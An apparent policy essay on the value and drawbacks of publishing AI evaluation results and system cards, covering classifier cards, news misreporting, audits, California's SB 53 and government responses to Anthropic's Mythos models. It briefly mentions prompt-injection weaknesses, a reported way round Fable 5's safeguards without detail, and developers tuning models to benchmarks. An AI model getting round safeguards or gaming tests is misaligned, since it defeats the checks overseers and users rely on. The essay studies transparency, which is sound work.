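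Frontier system cards also contain results that outsiders could not produce, such as how a model performs with its safeguards switched off. But developers choose what to reveal, and they may leave out what matters most. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, told the University of Cambridge that developers are "much more forthcoming" about what their agents can do than about safety. The index found published security incidents or concerns for only five of its 30 agents, and documented vulnerabilities to prompt injection for only two.

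Omissions can matter to people who will never use the model. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) discusses LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures used to train many image models. A 2023 study found images of child sexual abuse in it. Huang and colleagues argue that the model cards said too little about where the training data came from to reveal this kind of risk.

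Outsiders can still learn facts from a selective report that they would not have found themselves, including embarrassing ones such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse filter. But a subject that the report doesn't mention may also have problems.

### Whether readers understand it

Experts have often understood published results well enough to correct them, as Martínez did with GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Officials need less detail. Huang and colleagues note that a plain description without enough detail for AI researchers can still help a policy audience understand enough to ask follow-up questions.

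Most people, however, learn about evaluations from the news, where the meaning of even a simple figure can change. OpenAI said that in early internal tests its classifier reduced the number of images needing review by 48%, while finding about as many abusive images as its existing system. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported this correctly. But UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, summarising an article in The Hill, reported that the tool falsely flagged 48% fewer images. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI annuncia un tool per rilevare i CSAM* made the same change and added that the tool found more images than other tools.

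Another published figure shows how much this matters. According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts in a test on production images. If the same share applies to the 48% comparison, then for every 100 images the existing system flags, the results are roughly these:

| | Existing system | New classifier |
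|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 100 | 52 |
| Abusive images among them | 37 | 37 |
| False alarms | 63 | 15 |

False alarms would fall by about 77%, so the misreported version makes the classifier look worse than it is. The 72% may come from a different test, which would change the 77% figure. But if both systems find the same number of abusive images, a 48% drop in flagged images always means a larger percentage drop in false alarms.

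Misreporting is a reason to publish figures more carefully, but it doesn't make them useless. Readers can catch this mistake only because OpenAI published several numbers that must be consistent with each other. In the table, the share of flagged images that are abusive rises from 37% to 72%, which matches OpenAI's separate claim that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. If OpenAI had written only that the classifier was "significantly better", readers could not have checked the claim.

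### What makes the classifier card usable

The card describes the classifier's intended use, the categories it sorts images into, and the data used to train and test it. It also covers the trade-off between recall (the share of abusive images that the classifier flags) and precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive). Users choose the score at which an image gets flagged. If they lower it, they find more abuse but have to look at more harmless images. A police unit searching for a victim may be willing to look at more harmless images than a website with three reviewers would be.

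The breakdown by race is probably the most important detail. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. An overall average would have hidden this gap, as it would have for the smile detector in the first model card.

A child-safety team that knows about the gap can send more images to human reviewers or add a second tool. François and colleagues say that, in their experience, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. They give no figures for this. François isn't a neutral observer of OpenAI's classifier, because she is the founding president of ROOST, a safety-tools organisation that helped develop it. But she and her co-authors drew attention to the classifier's worst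 result and asked OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

Eight days is too short to find out whether users changed anything because of the card. But the card does show that a result is easy to act on when an identifiable user can connect it to a decision. Some of OpenAI's other reports contain such results. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a model that sorts content according to a written policy, and warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. A buyer who reads this may choose a different tool.

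Precise numbers alone don't give customers something they can act on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a card for an image generator, carefully defines several detection rates, including the share of rule-breaking images that the filter on users' requests catches but the filter on finished images misses. These rates help a reader judge how much each filter contributes, but OpenAI, not the customer, controls the filters. The same is true of most threshold verdicts for frontier models. A customer can do little with the finding that a model is below CB-2, so any action has to come from the developer or a government.

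### Whether publication has changed what anyone does

The best evidence comes from an outside audit rather than a developer's own report. *Gender Shades* (2018) showed that facial analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of other people. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then checked what happened after the audit named these companies.

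All three companies named in Gender Shades released new versions of their systems within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, and found error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

This makes it likely that public criticism sped up the improvements. But Gender Shades had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can compare their improvement over the same period with that of the named companies. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, and the named companies may have tuned their programs to them. A company that outsiders criticise by name is also under more pressure than one that reports its own faults deep in a long document.

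The best-documented case of a published system card contributing to action involves a California law, SB 53. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini included the "on the cusp" statement about biological threats. California's governor had asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, their final report quoted the card as evidence that the risk had grown since their draft of March 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill was meant to implement the report's recommendations.

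However, the experts had published their draft before the card came out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also drew on many other kinds of evidence, including empirical research and historical analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the law to a year of rethinking after the governor vetoed a broader bill in September 2024. OpenAI's sentence strengthened an existing case, and California would probably have passed a similar law without it.

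The response to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was faster, but its cause is harder to identify. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks in the week of the launch. Anthropic had publicly claimed that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, but it had also discussed these abilities with officials before the release, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that warnings about the systems banks use to send money were another cause. The response therefore correlates with publication, but its timing doesn't show that publication caused it.

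It is also unclear who decided to hold the model back. Anthropic had announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because of the danger of misuse. But *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett described the delay as one of the steps the government was taking. Either way, the decision seems to have followed from the tests and private talks, and would not have required a public report.

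Some banks and other institutions did begin fixing weaknesses in their software. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) adds that the Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months after it warned the banks. A published score can prompt a bank to look for flaws, but the bank needs the model or something like it to find them.

In June, the US government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to a reported method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, not to anything in the system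 card. This is Anthropic's own account, and the letter it received gave no details. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls by 1 July without a public explanation.

There is also little evidence about purchases. OpenAI adapted its public system card into the *Model Card for GPT-4o* for FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. Federal buyers evidently wanted such a document, but this doesn't show that any result in it affected a decision. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. The new cards were moderately correlated with more weekly downloads. Users may have found the models easier to understand, but they didn't necessarily choose safer ones.

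Publication could also lead developers to test more thoroughly, because they know that people will read the results. This is plausible, and OpenAI's biology reporting did become more detailed after outsiders criticised the earlier cards. But the company may have had other reasons, such as stronger models and new laws. When OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it was responding to its own test results, so the pause is good evidence that testing is useful but doesn't show that publishing the results is.

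This is the weakest part of the argument, since none of the cases above shows a developer delaying a release because of an evaluation it had published. The cases do show that named companies respond to criticism and that officials use the reports as evidence, which is enough to justify publication if it has few drawbacks.

### Misuse, competition and tests as targets

An attacker could use published results to choose a model or to find a gap in a safeguard. François and colleagues reply that security experts broadly agree that secrecy alone is not enough, because attackers find weaknesses anyway. They recommend "defense in depth", which means using several protections so that one failure doesn't let an attacker through. Partnership on AI similarly finds that sharing information about security incidents helps people detect threats faster.

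The reply is convincing for most error rates, but a company can't take back a published procedure for growing a virus. François and colleagues suggest a compromise for child-safety tools. A trusted organisation would keep the test images on its own server, run each developer's classifier on them and return the results in a standard format. Governments could test frontier models for weapons knowledge in a similar way.

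The second drawback is that publication may help competitors and speed up the race between developers. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish used this argument to defend the cuts to METR's report. Competitors can't copy a method from a score, but they can learn from it that something is possible and be encouraged to attempt it. This effect is probably small for a model already on sale, because competitors can test the product themselves.

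Competition can also favour safety. François and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose models began to document them partly because customers could choose between hundreds of models and trusted the documented ones more. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* argues for publishing tests of children's AI products in the hope of starting a "race to the top". It cites the fall in electrocutions from hairdryers in the United States, from about 13 a year to one in seven years, after Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, tightened its standards in the early 1990s. But manufacturers had to make safer hairdryers to meet those standards. If customers prefer a more capable model to a safer one, publishing both scores could just as well speed up the race for capability.

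Benchmarks may also become targets. Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to improve the score itself, even if the model's broader ability hardly changes. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but not training on very similar tasks. Publishing is only part of the cause, because a company can also tune its models to internal tests that managers watch. It helps to have someone other than the developer hold the test. Changing the test regularly also helps, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, as with the two versions of FrontierMath.

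### Publicity and the penalty on candour

A safety report can also be advertising. A developer that says its model can break into every major browser is warning the public, but it is also telling customers that the model is very good at finding bugs. Staufer thinks developers who publish a lot about capability and little about safety are engaged in a weaker form of "safety washing". OpenAI also had a reason to seek good publicity for its child-safety work. The Indian Express notes that eight state attorneys general had sued the company a month earlier over alleged harm to users, including teenagers.

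A company's results can be true even if it published them to help sales. Readers can check whether the report includes results that a marketing department would have preferred to leave out, such as the 61.3% in the classifier card, and whether the company ran tests that the product could have failed. A report that passes both checks is useful evidence.

Conversely, candour can hurt a company. Rodriguez and colleagues call fear of criticism or legal liability a major obstacle to transparency. OpenAI now has to answer for its classifier's much lower detection rate on images tagged as Black. Its competitors may do better or worse, but they have published nothing to criticise. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers", because nobody wants to publish imperfect results before others exist for comparison.

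System cards for frontier models have the same problem. Simula could criticise how Anthropic presented Mythos 5's safety declines only because Anthropic had published them. A company that had skipped the tests would have had no declines to report. The criticism was still fair, and Simula handled the problem reasonably well by saying that the other companies had similar weaknesses.

In theory, customers could remove the penalty by distrusting companies that publish nothing. Suppose that five companies sell classifiers that detect 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of abusive images, and that buyers assume a company that publishes nothing is average for the silent group. That average is 70% at first, so the two best companies gain by publishing. The average of the other three is then 60%, so the company at 70% publishes as well, and soon the one at 60% does too. Only the worst company has no reason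 to publish, and buyers can then infer that it is the worst.

Real markets don't work this well. Buyers may not notice that a result is missing, a company may not have run the test, and publishing may bring lawsuits as well as customers. The market for these classifiers is also very small, and François and colleagues say that switching suppliers is expensive. Buyers who can't easily switch have little power to punish a company for not publishing.

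Reviewers could reduce the penalty for disclosing bad results by listing missing tests next to them, so that a company that reports a decline doesn't automatically look worse than one that reports nothing. A legal duty to run and publish the same basic tests would be more effective because it would apply to every company at once. How much the penalty reduces disclosure today is unknown. François and colleagues argue from experience, and Anthropic kept publishing very long cards after Simula's criticism.

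Most of these drawbacks depend on what a developer publishes. They are likely to outweigh the benefits mainly when it publishes weapons procedures or research methods, so they don't justify secrecy in general.

### Scores without reasons, or reasons without scores

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have built equally capable models and run the same tests. Alder publishes every score and the settings for each test, but no reasoning. Birch publishes a careful argument that its model is below the threshold for biological weapons, but redacts every number.

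A regulator that can demand the numbers is better off with Birch's argument than with Alder's hundreds of scores. The argument identifies the danger Birch considered, the assumptions it made and the evidence it relied on, so officials know what to ask for and can hold the company to what it said. With only the scores, they would have to work out for themselves why Alder thought the release was safe, and Alder could deny ever having claimed that it was.

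If a regulator can't demand the numbers, or needs a year in court to get them, it can check only whether Birch's argument is consistent. That makes Alder's scores more valuable.

A researcher would usually prefer Alder's scores, because she can compare them with those of human experts, look for contradictions and make her own argument about the risk. Birch's report might let her notice a gap in the reasoning, such as an assumption that good design is enough to make a weapon, but she couldn't tell whether the model missed the threshold by one point or by 40. Alder's scores would help her much less if the tests were private and she didn't know what the questions were like.

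How useful each report is to a customer depends on the task. A child-safety team needs Alder's error rates to set a cut-off, and Birch's argument about biological weapons doesn't help with that. A small law firm may find neither report useful, because it has nobody to interpret 300 scores and there may be no score for how often the model invents a court case.

The answers differ because each reader can fill in different missing information. The regulator can order a company to hand over numbers, and the researcher can supply reasoning. The law firm can do neither, but it can try the model on its own old cases. A short list of the model's common mistakes would help it most, so that it knows what to look for.
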